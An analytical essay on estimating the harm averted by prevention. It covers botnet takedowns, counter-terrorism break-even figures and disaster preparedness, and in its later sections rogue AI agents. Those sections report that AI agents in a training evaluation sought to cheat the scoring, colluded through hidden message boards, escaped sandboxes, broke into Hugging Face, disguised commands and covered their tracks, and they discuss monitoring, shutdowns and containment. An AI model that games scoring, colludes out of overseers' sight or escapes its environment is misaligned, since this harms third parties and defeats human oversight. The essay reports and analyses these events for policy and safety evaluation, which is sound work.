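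The collateral cost could still have been large if no one had classified the domains. If a wrongful seizure costs the owner €10,000, seizing all 1,014 legitimate domains in 2018 would have cost about €10 million. That is about a third of the €29 million a year that victims lost to Avalanche, on a cautious reading of Eurojust's figures. Seizing 23 of them would have cost €230,000.

More checking by hand would reduce the errors further. When the researchers lowered the target error rate from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the share of domains the model could classify alone fell to 36 percent. Because the agency pays for the extra checking but the mistakes harm website owners and infected users, an agency that looks only at its own budget will check too little.

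### Break-even analysis

A break-even analysis can be written as a minimum probability. Suppose that a loss *L* would have probability *p* without the intervention. An intervention that cuts this probability by a fraction *r* averts an expected loss of *r* × *p* × *L*. If it costs *C* and does collateral harm *K*, it pays when:

p > (C + K) / (rL)

For a loss that can happen many times a year, *p* is the expected number of losses and can be greater than one.

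Suppose a loader takedown costs $5 million, does $1 million of collateral harm and cuts ransomware attacks through that loader by 30 percent for a year. If an attack costs $2.1 million, the figure implied by CISA's estimate, the harm averted exceeds the $6 million total if there would otherwise have been at least ten attacks that year. If an attack costs $21,000, the average in complaints to the FBI, the minimum rises to just over 950.

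Readers can compare the threshold with what they know about the loader, so the analyst doesn't have to claim that the takedown averted a particular number of attacks. But the analyst still needs values for *L* and *r*, which are as uncertain here as in any other estimate of averted harm.

One solution is to test extreme values of *r*. If an intervention would need an implausibly large number of attacks to break even when *r* is 100 percent, it is not worth its cost, however effective it is. If it breaks even at the lowest plausible *r*, it is worth its cost. The method cannot determine whether interventions between these extremes are worthwhile.

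### Four attacks a day

The best-known use of break-even analysis on prevention concerns US counter-terrorism. In *Terror, Security, and Money*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) estimated that annual spending on domestic security had risen by $75 billion since September 11, 2001. They made what they considered a generous assumption, that the extra money cut the risk by 45 percentage points. They put the loss from an attack like the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010 at $100 million. On these figures, the extra spending would break even only if 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day, would otherwise succeed ($75 billion divided by 45 percent of $100 million).

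The threshold was more than 30 a year for attacks like the 2005 London bombings, about one a year for attacks on the scale of September 11, and one every 30 years for a nuclear explosion in New York.

The spending has to avert only 750 of the smaller attacks, which is $75 billion divided by $100 million and doesn't depend on *r*. Mueller and Stewart mistakenly wrote that it would have to prevent all 1,667. At 45 percent, 1,667 is the number of attacks that terrorists would have carried out without the spending.

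Mueller and Stewart make this distinction in their later paper, *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014), where they assume that the extra spending stopped 50 percent of attacks and that older measures and public vigilance stopped another 45 percent. They also raise the loss from a Times Square bomb to $500 million, which cuts the number of such attacks needed to justify the spending by a factor of five.

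On these assumptions, 5 percent of attacks would still succeed. The last column of the table shows how many attacks would succeed if the spending just broke even.

| Type of attack | Loss | Attacks without any counter-terrorism | Averted by the extra spending | Still succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year | 750 a year | 75 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 150 a year | 15 a year |
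| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 15 a year | 3 every 2 years |
| September 11, 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 3 every 8 years | 1 every 27 years |
| Nuclear bomb in New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 67 years | 1 every 670 years |

Islamist terrorists killed 19 people in the United States in the twelve years after September 11, 13 of them at Fort Hood. If counterterrorism spending had broken even by preventing attacks the size of Fort Hood, about 900 others would still have succeeded in the same period, so it clearly did not pay for itself that way. But even if the spending was worthwhile, we should expect twelve years without another September 11, because on these assumptions such an attack would succeed only once every 27 years. The spending can therefore be justified only by its effect on very large attacks, about which the record contains little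 evidence.

This method can justify some counter-terrorism spending. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counter-terrorism. If that work cut the risk by 90 percent, it would pay for itself as long as an attack on the scale of September 11 would otherwise have happened once every 60 years. Mueller and Stewart think some readers may find that plausible. They are much more critical of air marshals and full-body airport scanners, which together cost nearly as much and seem to reduce the risk very little.

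Both papers also leave out most of the collateral cost. The later one mentions nearly $50 billion a year in other costs, such as time spent in airport queues. Adding this as *K* would raise every threshold by almost two thirds. Airport delays also lead to road deaths, because some people drive instead of flying, and driving is more dangerous. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate of at least 500 extra road deaths a year, so airport security would have to save at least that many lives a year to offset them. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, the published version of their 2011 paper, also lists delays to passengers whom the no-fly list wrongly identified. These passengers are in much the same position as the owners of wrongly seized domains.

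### Extreme losses, deterrence and fear

Someone who thinks terrorists might well detonate a nuclear bomb in New York could accept the whole calculation and still support the spending. Mueller and Stewart reply that this person should want the money spent on preventing nuclear terrorism. This is a good reply, since guards and barriers at ordinary buildings would be unlikely to halve the risk of a nuclear attack.

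Mueller and Stewart have a weaker answer on wars. The spending would be justified at a similar rate if it prevented about one attack every 30 years that would have led to another war as expensive as the one in Iraq. Unlike nuclear terrorism, such an attack has already happened once. The two recommend guarding against overreaction instead, and they give several examples of presidents who responded to attacks with restraint and suffered no political harm. But a security agency can't control how a future president will respond, so it has some reason to count part of the cost of such a war.

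Another objection is that security measures deter people who never get as far as a plot, so a list of foiled plots understates the benefit. Mueller and Stewart point out that determined terrorists could have switched to the many unguarded targets. There were also few plots in the months just after September 11, before most of the new measures were in place. The table also weakens the objection, at least for small attacks. If one attack the size of Fort Hood succeeded each year, the spending would break even only if counter-terrorism stopped more than 99.9 percent of such attacks. It is hard to believe that security measures deter so many attacks when anyone with a gun can find an unguarded crowd.

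Terrorism also frightens people more than other dangers do, and the fear itself does harm. The Boston bombers killed three people, but much of the estimated $500 million loss came from cancelled travel, closed businesses and the search for the attackers. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested valuing a death from terrorism at twice the usual $6 million to $7 million. Even if analysts doubled the entire loss, the spending would still have to prevent 750 attacks like Fort Hood a year to break even, down from 1,500. Fear could justify somewhat more spending, but not the full amount.

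### What voters reward

Governments may spend too little on prevention for the opposite reason, because few people notice it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters with votes in US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, adjusting for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election.

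Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no significant effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

The researchers also estimated, in their preferred model, that 1 percent more spending on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49 million. The extra spending would have cost $6.7 million, so each dollar saved $7.37. Because flood defences last longer than four years, the researchers added the savings in later cycles, using a 4 percent interest rate and 6 percent annual depreciation, and reached a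 total of about $15 per dollar.

The standard error of the $15 estimate implies a 95 percent interval of about $3 to $27. The government also tends to spend on preparedness in places that have just had a disaster, where damage would probably have fallen anyway. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for earlier damage, which reduced the estimated effect by about a fifth. They also warn that $15 is an average. If the government funds the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will save less. But the estimate covers only property and crops, so it leaves out any lives saved.

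Preparedness breaks even if it saves a little over $1 per dollar spent, and even the bottom of the interval is well above that. We can therefore be fairly confident that the spending was worthwhile on average, but much less sure that it saved $15 per dollar.

### Whether better estimates would win support

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters cared only about disaster relief, not preparedness. One possible reason they suggested is that voters can't see how much damage a disaster would have done without preparedness. If that is right, a credible estimate of averted harm might change voters' minds.

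Later research suggests that voters may not need persuading to support prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, found in national surveys that large majorities wanted more spending on prevention, even at the expense of relief or other programmes. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. People may give survey answers that make them look responsible, but ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

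These findings are consistent with the election results. Gilens and his co-authors accept that prevention spending has had little effect on elections, and suggest that voters don't know about it. Relief follows a disaster that is in the news, whereas a new flood wall gets little attention. The survey told respondents what each candidate had done, which real voters seldom know. Politicians may also misread the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think voters care more about relief.

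Some evidence suggests that information about benefits also matters. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study which found that people opposed the spending because they lacked information or had misconceptions about the advantages of preparedness, rather than because they lacked experience with disasters. But Gilens and colleagues point out that over 60 percent of respondents in that study supported spending between $2 million and $14 million on a dam that would avert $20 million of damage in a flood. By the break-even formula, a $14 million dam is worthwhile only if the chance of such a flood during its lifetime is above 70 percent. Many people may therefore support prevention without checking whether the expected savings exceed the cost.

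Counter-terrorism spending is further evidence that support doesn't depend on good estimates. It rose by $75 billion a year, although a National Research Council committee found in 2010 that the Department of Homeland Security had no adequate way of analysing the risk. Mueller and Stewart could find no media coverage of the committee's conclusion. The spending was visible and was a response to an attack that everyone remembered.

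Better estimates alone are therefore unlikely to win much support for prevention. They are more useful to the officials who choose between projects, if those officials want to know the answer. To win over voters, an agency first has to make sure they hear about the work, and it may help to show who benefited. Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals. The FBI could point to hospitals and schools that had received Hive decryption keys, but the people a sinkhole protects usually never learn that it protected them.

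## Counting the harm prevented by stopping rogue AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, for example by writing and running code. A rogue AI agent acts outside the control of those responsible for it. The responders who detect, contain or remove such agents may be developers, cloud providers or government agencies. Like the police who run a sinkhole, they spend money to protect people who may never hear about it. They have only a short record to show that the money was well spent.

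### The Hugging Face break-in

In early July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws by launching tens of thousands of agents on a set of problems called ExploitGym. The designers of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its problems can't be solved in the intended way, and many agents that received one of these looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. Together they tried to find out how OpenAI would score them, which led them to break into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

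In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They could do this because the shared store still held more than 70,000 messages and files, and OpenAI gave them transcripts of about 1,300 agents, including their reasoning. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company separately recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from logs on a code sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs).

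Few botnet investigators have had records this good, but the records do have gaps. The agents' computing environments sometimes reset, which erased recent activity, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained commands that agents had disguised as other commands. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. That was far too much for three people to read, so they used other AI agents to analyse it and had to correct several of those agents' errors. The totals are therefore approximate, and probably a little low.

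These counts also depend on the unit. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the break-in to a single "autonomous AI agent system", while Wijk and colleagues count 700 attackers. A responder could truthfully report stopping either one intrusion or 700 rogue agents, and the averted harm would be the same.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the harm prevented by stopping the agents. Hugging Face found that they had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and it saw no sign of tampering with the public models. Those findings describe harm that had already happened. The METR investigation did not cover how far the break-in went or what would have happened next.

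A run rate, the usual starting point, doesn't help much here. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of recovered actions for each day.

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Moving through Hugging Face's servers |
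| July 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and covering tracks |

Thirty more days would have meant about 230,000 actions at the July 11 rate, or about 34,000 at the July 13 rate. An action is also a poor unit of harm, since copying out one sensitive file may do more damage than a thousand failed login attempts.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, but their activity had already fallen by half the day before. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, including those of all the central coordinators Wijk and colleagues identified, and the investigators don't know why. An analyst who compared July 11 with July 14 would credit Hugging Face with the whole decline, which is the same mistake as crediting police with the lull before the Emotet takedown.

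What the agents would have done if they had not been stopped also depends on their goals. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand the scoring. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If so, most of the agents might have stopped on their own once they found nothing useful about the scorer, in which case the averted harm was small. But the evidence about their goals comes largely from the models' written reasoning, which Fortune notes is not always an accurate guide to a model's goals.

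Some evidence also supports a larger figure. After agents lost access to Hugging Face, they compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some of this may have been displacement from Hugging Face, but it also suggests that at least some agents would not have stopped on their own.

As with Hive, the July response can also be compared with acting earlier. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Compared with a response in June, the July response averted no harm and allowed the whole break-in to happen.

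### Two pauses without a benefit figure

The cost of preventing a repeat is easier to see. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models and refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research". New monitoring systems use about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity they monitor, so OpenAI spends about $200 million on monitoring for every $1 billion it spends running the monitored models.

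On September 20, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the company's second pause in three months. It lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

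OpenAI has not published a dollar cost for the pause or an estimate of the harm it averted. Reaching a chatbot probably did little damage. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that reviewers received it three minutes later. Nearly all the benefit of the pause must therefore come from the repairs preventing later incidents, which are the hardest to count.

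Developers disagree about whether pauses are worthwhile. In August, Anthropic, a rival developer, said it would not need to pause work on its most capable model if it followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). An outsider can't tell which company was right without knowing how much a pause reduces risk beyond what the other safeguards achieve.

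### What responders can count

Responders can already record several things that resemble the figures in takedown announcements.

| Count | Example from 2026 | What an estimate of averted harm also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Victims warned | Anthropic told two companies that its models had reached their servers | What the models would have done there next |
| Money or accounts recovered | Hugging Face revoked and replaced credentials | How many the agents would have used, and for what |
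| Copies removed | OpenAI deactivated the main model behind the July attack | How soon new copies would have appeared |
| Computing power reclaimed | No published total | How long the agents would have kept it |

Warnings are the most informative of these when the victim didn't already know. According to 北京商报, the two companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, so there is little doubt that Anthropic deserves credit for the discovery. A responder could follow up each warning by asking the company what it found and what finding it later would have cost. The FBI could have done the same with the victims who received Hive keys.

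Credentials are similar to the stolen passwords that police recovered from StealC. Free Press Journal's *Explained* reports that Hugging Face also began replacing other credentials as a precaution, so the number replaced will be higher than the number at risk.

The number of copies removed is the easiest measure to misread. A model is stored as a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can start as many copies as they like. Deleting 1,000 running copies achieves little if the file survives on a server that nobody has checked. An agent could also make the count ten times larger by running ten small copies instead of one large one, just as Avalanche's operators could have made police block ten times as many domain names.

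Computing power is the easiest loss to value because it has a market price. If responders take back 1,000 processors that each rent for $2 an hour, the owners regain $48,000 worth of computing a day. This amount counts as averted harm for each day the agents would otherwise have kept the processors. It doesn't include the effects of what the agents were using the processors for, which may matter much more.

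### Copies that multiply

The counts above include only the agents that responders found, not those that would have existed later. A botnet grows only if its operator keeps infecting computers, but a rogue agent that can copy itself might multiply without human help. The agents in the July incident did not multiply this way. Their numbers rose because OpenAI launched more of them, so the example below is invented.

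Suppose responders find 1,000 copies of a rogue agent that would otherwise have run for another 90 days. One copy running for one day is a copy-day. If the number of copies doubles every *T* days, the total over *D* days is:

copy-days = 1,000 × (T / ln 2) × (2^(D/T) − 1)

With no growth, the total would be 90,000. If the copies double every 10 days, they double nine times and the total is about 7.4 million. If they double every 20 days, the total is about 620,000.

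The copies also need computing power. If they can get only enough to run 50,000 copies, the faster-growing population reaches that limit after about 56 days and stays there.

| Doubling time | Copy-days, no limit | Copy-days, limit of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 7.4 million | 2.4 million |
| 20 days | 0.62 million | 0.62 million |
| No growth | 0.09 million | 0.09 million |

The limit makes no difference to the slower population, which reaches only about 23,000 copies by day 90.

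The total also depends on the choice of 90 days. Without a limit, the copies that double every 10 days would accumulate about 59 million copy-days over 120 days, eight times as many as over 90 days. With the limit, the total rises only from 2.4 million to 3.9 million. An analyst who assumes unlimited growth can therefore make the total almost as large as they like by choosing a later end date.

Responders could measure the growth rate, but not very precisely in the first few days. Suppose they count 1,000 copies on Monday and 1,414 on Saturday, which implies a doubling time of 10 days. If each count has a typical error of 10 percent, the true doubling time could easily be anywhere from 7 to 18 days. If nothing limited the number of copies, the 90-day total would be anywhere from 0.8 million to 75 million copy-days. With a limit of 50,000 copies, the range narrows to between 0.8 million and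 3 million. In this example, responders would improve the estimate more by spending an hour finding out how much computing power the agents could reach than by spending it recounting the copies.

To estimate the limit, responders could ask cloud companies how much suitable computing power is idle or poorly protected, and check how much money the agents have for renting more. They would also have to allow for copies that the agents have hidden. A survey that finds half the copies each time still measures the growth rate correctly, but it undercounts the total.

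The message board in the July incident shows that projecting early growth without a limit can overestimate how many agents would join. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. If growth had continued at that rate, all the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched would have joined within a day. Only about 1,200 joined in five days, probably because most agents had no reason to look for help.

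Converting copy-days into harm also requires an assumption about how much harm each copy does per day. If each copy uses $50 worth of stolen computing a day, the total is $369 million for the fast, unlimited population, $119 million for the fast population with a limit and $31 million for the slow one. But some copies do more harm than others. In the July incident, one agent sent about 10 percent of all the work assignments on the board during its active periods, and another found both the first working credentials and the first way of exploiting Hugging Face's servers. Stopping either early might have averted more harm than stopping a hundred of the others.

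Some incidents may become common enough to have an ordinary run rate. Jackson argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that damaging AI incidents could become a normal part of life, and mentions plausible ones that cost from millions to billions of dollars. If a dozen companies a year suffered such losses, responders could compare those companies with better-protected ones.

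A catastrophe that has never occurred has no past rate to extrapolate from. If the yearly chance were 1 percent, two years without one would be 98 percent likely. If it were 20 percent, they would be 64 percent likely. The record so far is too short to distinguish between those two risks.

### When a drastic shutdown would pay

Without a run rate, officials can still use a break-even analysis. Suppose shutting down networks and data centres would cost $10 billion, including the harm to everyone who depends on them, and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected benefit of the shutdown exceeds its cost if the chance of that loss would otherwise be above 2 percent.

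In August 2026, US lawmakers were stepping up work on one such measure, an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Congressman Ted Lieu.

The assumption that a shutdown halves the risk matters as much as the cost of the shutdown. This table shows how likely a $1 trillion loss must be before a shutdown is worth its cost.

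| Cost of the shutdown | Halves the risk | Cuts it by 10% | Cuts it by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 2% | 10% | Never pays |
| $100 billion | 20% | Never pays | Never pays |

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, examines three last resorts against a rogue AI that has spread around the world. It gives reasons to expect high costs and small reductions in risk from them.

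The most extreme measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. One explosion produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. The pulse might do more damage to power grids, which people would need to keep fighting the AI. If the pulse hurt people more than the AI, the measure would increase the risk, and no probability would be high enough to justify it.

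Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Suppose a measure that costs $10 billion and halves the risk has a 5 percent chance of starting a war that costs another $1 trillion. The expected cost of the war is $50 billion, so the break-even probability rises from 2 percent to 12 percent.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but may not work. One way is to disable the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of their 12 operators are based in the United States, so the US government might be able to do this quickly. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting cables is no more promising, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables,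 as well as satellites and private networks. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without the internet.

Vermeer also considers releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Such programs would be more targeted, but nobody has built them for this purpose and they might escape control themselves. Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide. A $10 billion measure that cuts the risk by 1 percent isn't worth using on the table's figures, even if catastrophe is otherwise certain.

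How much risk a shutdown removes also depends on what happens afterwards. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containing a rogue AI from neutralising it, and warns that dormant copies could start again when the restrictions end. A shutdown that leaves such copies behind may only postpone the loss, though it still has some value if responders use the delay to find them.

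Gruetzemacher also suggests preparing for shutdowns, for example by protecting supplies of food and medicine and building spare power capacity. If preparation cut the cost of the $10 billion shutdown to $5 billion, the break-even probability would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent. Some of these preparations would also help in an earthquake or an ordinary cyberattack, so they may be worthwhile even if nobody ever orders the shutdown.

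### Not knowing who is responsible

Officials need to know who or what is behind an attack before they can estimate what a shutdown would achieve. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise they ran four times at RAND with current and former US officials and policy analysts. The players acted as senior national security officials after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, they did not know who was behind it. The second half was set a week later, when they learned that AI agents had acted without human control and were spreading worldwide.

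The players' preferred responses depended on who they thought was responsible, and some were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, but if a rogue AI had, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They also asked how emergency measures would affect the economy and society, and nobody could tell them. An agency in that position doesn't know how much harm a shutdown would cause or how much risk it would remove.

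Uncertainty about the attacker raises the break-even probability. Suppose officials think there is a 60 percent chance that rogue agents are responsible, and the $10 billion shutdown would do nothing against human attackers. The shutdown is then worth its cost only if the agents, assuming they are responsible, have more than a 3.3 percent chance of causing the $1 trillion loss.

Waiting for better evidence also does harm, because the agents keep copying themselves. The exercise allowed a week for identifying the attacker. In that time, the number of copies would grow by 62 percent if it doubled every 10 days, and by 27 percent if it doubled every 20 days. Officials who know the growth rate can compare that increase with the harm of shutting down networks by mistake.

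Some measures are worthwhile whoever is responsible. The players suggested isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Such measures are also much cheaper. If isolating one data centre costs $10 million and cuts the risk of the $1 trillion loss by 1 percent, it breaks even at a probability of 0.1 percent.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

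Critics can object that a break-even probability is useless if nobody can say whether the real probability is above it. Rogue AI agents have never caused a catastrophe, so there is no frequency to compare with the 2 percent. One expert may think the chance is 0.1 percent and another 20 percent, and neither can prove the other wrong. Officials might choose the number that supports what they already want to do.

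Another problem is that the threshold depends on the assumed size of the loss. Raising that assumption from $1 trillion to $1,000 trillion lowers the threshold for the same shutdown from 2 percent to 0.002 percent, which almost any measure can meet. The same argument would apply to every later alarm. Fifty $10 billion shutdowns in a year would cost $500 billion, and would be hard to defend if each responded to a separate false alarm.

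Officials have to decide even when the chance of harm is uncertain. If they refuse to order a shutdown that would be worthwhile at any chance above 2 percent, and they accept the figures for its cost and effect, they are acting as if the chance is lower than that. Stating this threshold lets other people challenge the judgement, and it means nobody has to agree on a precise probability. If credible estimates range from 0.1 to 20 percent, officials can approve a measure with a threshold of 0.05 percent and reject one with a threshold of 30 percent.

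This reply is convincing for cheap, targeted measures and for extremely destructive ones. It is much less helpful for the $10 billion shutdown, whose 2 percent threshold is well within the range of disagreement about the chance of catastrophe. The shutdown's effect is just as uncertain. If it might cut the risk by 5 to 50 percent, the threshold could be anywhere from 2 to 20 percent. Officials would do better to reduce that uncertainty, for example by testing whether they can isolate a region's networks and how long agents in a simulation take to get around the isolation.

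The threat of repeated alarms is a reason to keep records of them. Each record should estimate the probability that the alarm is real, given the evidence available at the time. Officials can then check the estimates as a group, though not individually. If 50 alarms rated at 10 percent all turn out to be false, the ratings were probably too high, because accurate ratings would produce that result only about once in 200 times. The check works only for alarms that investigators can later classify as real or false, and a shutdown may destroy the evidence they need.

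An expert's interpretation of the July incident could also change the estimate. One of the METR investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one. The incident is good evidence that agents can cooperate on a large attack that nobody asked for, but weaker evidence that they could cause a $1 trillion loss, which would require them to do far more damage and to keep going when people tried to stop them.

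### Baselines from incident reports

Responders will need to know how often incidents happen without a new safeguard, and two state laws could provide some of the data. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

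Calculating a rate from a count of incidents requires a record of how much the agents ran. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during tests. That count would be much more worrying in 100 tests than in a million. Anthropic's own review is more useful because it gives the number of runs. According to 北京商报, it found three escapes in more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, or about one in 47,000.

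Three escapes are still too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 16,000 runs to one in 230,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new safeguard had halved the rate, Anthropic would need about two million runs before the change and another two million after it. Near misses, such as blocked attempts to reach the internet, are more common and would show a change sooner, but they are a good substitute for escapes only if blocked and successful attempts tend to rise and fall together.

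The start of a reporting law can also look like a surge in incidents, because developers begin to report incidents they previously kept private. An increase in New York from 2026 to 2027 should therefore not simply be attributed to the agents. Inconsistent definitions can also mislead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, notes that the company's separate safety framework may define catastrophic risk differently. If companies switch between definitions, or each uses its own, their totals can't be combined.

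The laws apply only to the largest developers. A rogue agent built on a smaller company's model could be missing from the data, and so could near misses if they don't meet the legal definition of a serious incident. Developers could report both voluntarily, with names removed.

### Forecasts, staged responses and access to logs

Responders should record a forecast before they act, as police should before a raid. For agents that copy themselves, the forecast should include the number of copies after a week and a month, the growth rate, and the limit on computing power. It should also give the date of the first warning sign, so that evaluators can compare the actual response with an earlier response as well as with no response. Responders should store the forecast where the agents can't read or change it.

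By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board. OpenAI saved the copy that Wijk and colleagues used on July 20. The investigators think the agents probably didn't alter the board before then, but they can't rule it out. They could have checked against a second copy on a machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones.

Responders could also stage their response in random order, as defenders could when they notify botnet victims. If a rogue agent is running in ten data centres and responders can isolate only five on the first day, they could pick the five at random and use the others to measure how fast the copies grow without interference. Leaving 500 copies running for an extra day adds a little over 500 copy-days, which is small compared with the millions in the example above.

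Staging is safe only if the agents in the second group don't learn from what happens to the first. In July, agents used the message board to warn one another about risks, and they passed on new techniques within hours. Agents that hide or speed up their copying after the first raid would do extra harm and make the response look more effective than it was. Staging is therefore better suited to accidents, such as faulty agents using up a shared resource, than to agents actively resisting control.

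Automatic alerts offer a safer comparison. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. If the monitoring system gives each run a score, analysts could compare runs just above the alert threshold with runs just below it. The two groups should be very similar apart from the alert, so a difference in what happens next is probably due to the response. OpenAI would have to record what happened in the runs below the threshold as well as in those its staff stopped.

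Unlike police, responders can also run the same agents again. Researchers could start the model on the same task 100 times in a sealed copy of the affected systems, without cutting off its access. If it attacked another service in 30 of those runs, they could estimate the chance of such an attack at 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 22 to 40 percent. The model might behave differently if it recognised the test, and the copy would lack many of the targets on the real internet. Even so, this would be much closer to observing the counterfactual than anything available for Emotet or Hive.

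Wijk and colleagues could not try this, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model and barred even its own researchers from using it. That is an understandable precaution with a model that has just taken part in an attack, but a company could take it and still agree in advance on the conditions under which outside researchers may test the model.

Outsiders need access to the logs because the company that pays for the response has an interest in making it look successful. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, and OpenAI was unusually open with the investigators. But on their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received nearly 1,200 for the third visit and had to revise their report substantially.

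The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to examine whether agents would have behaved even worse in other circumstances, and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The July investigation took six days on OpenAI's premises. Its agreed scope excluded both that question and the extent of the break-in, which would both need to be answered to estimate the harm averted.
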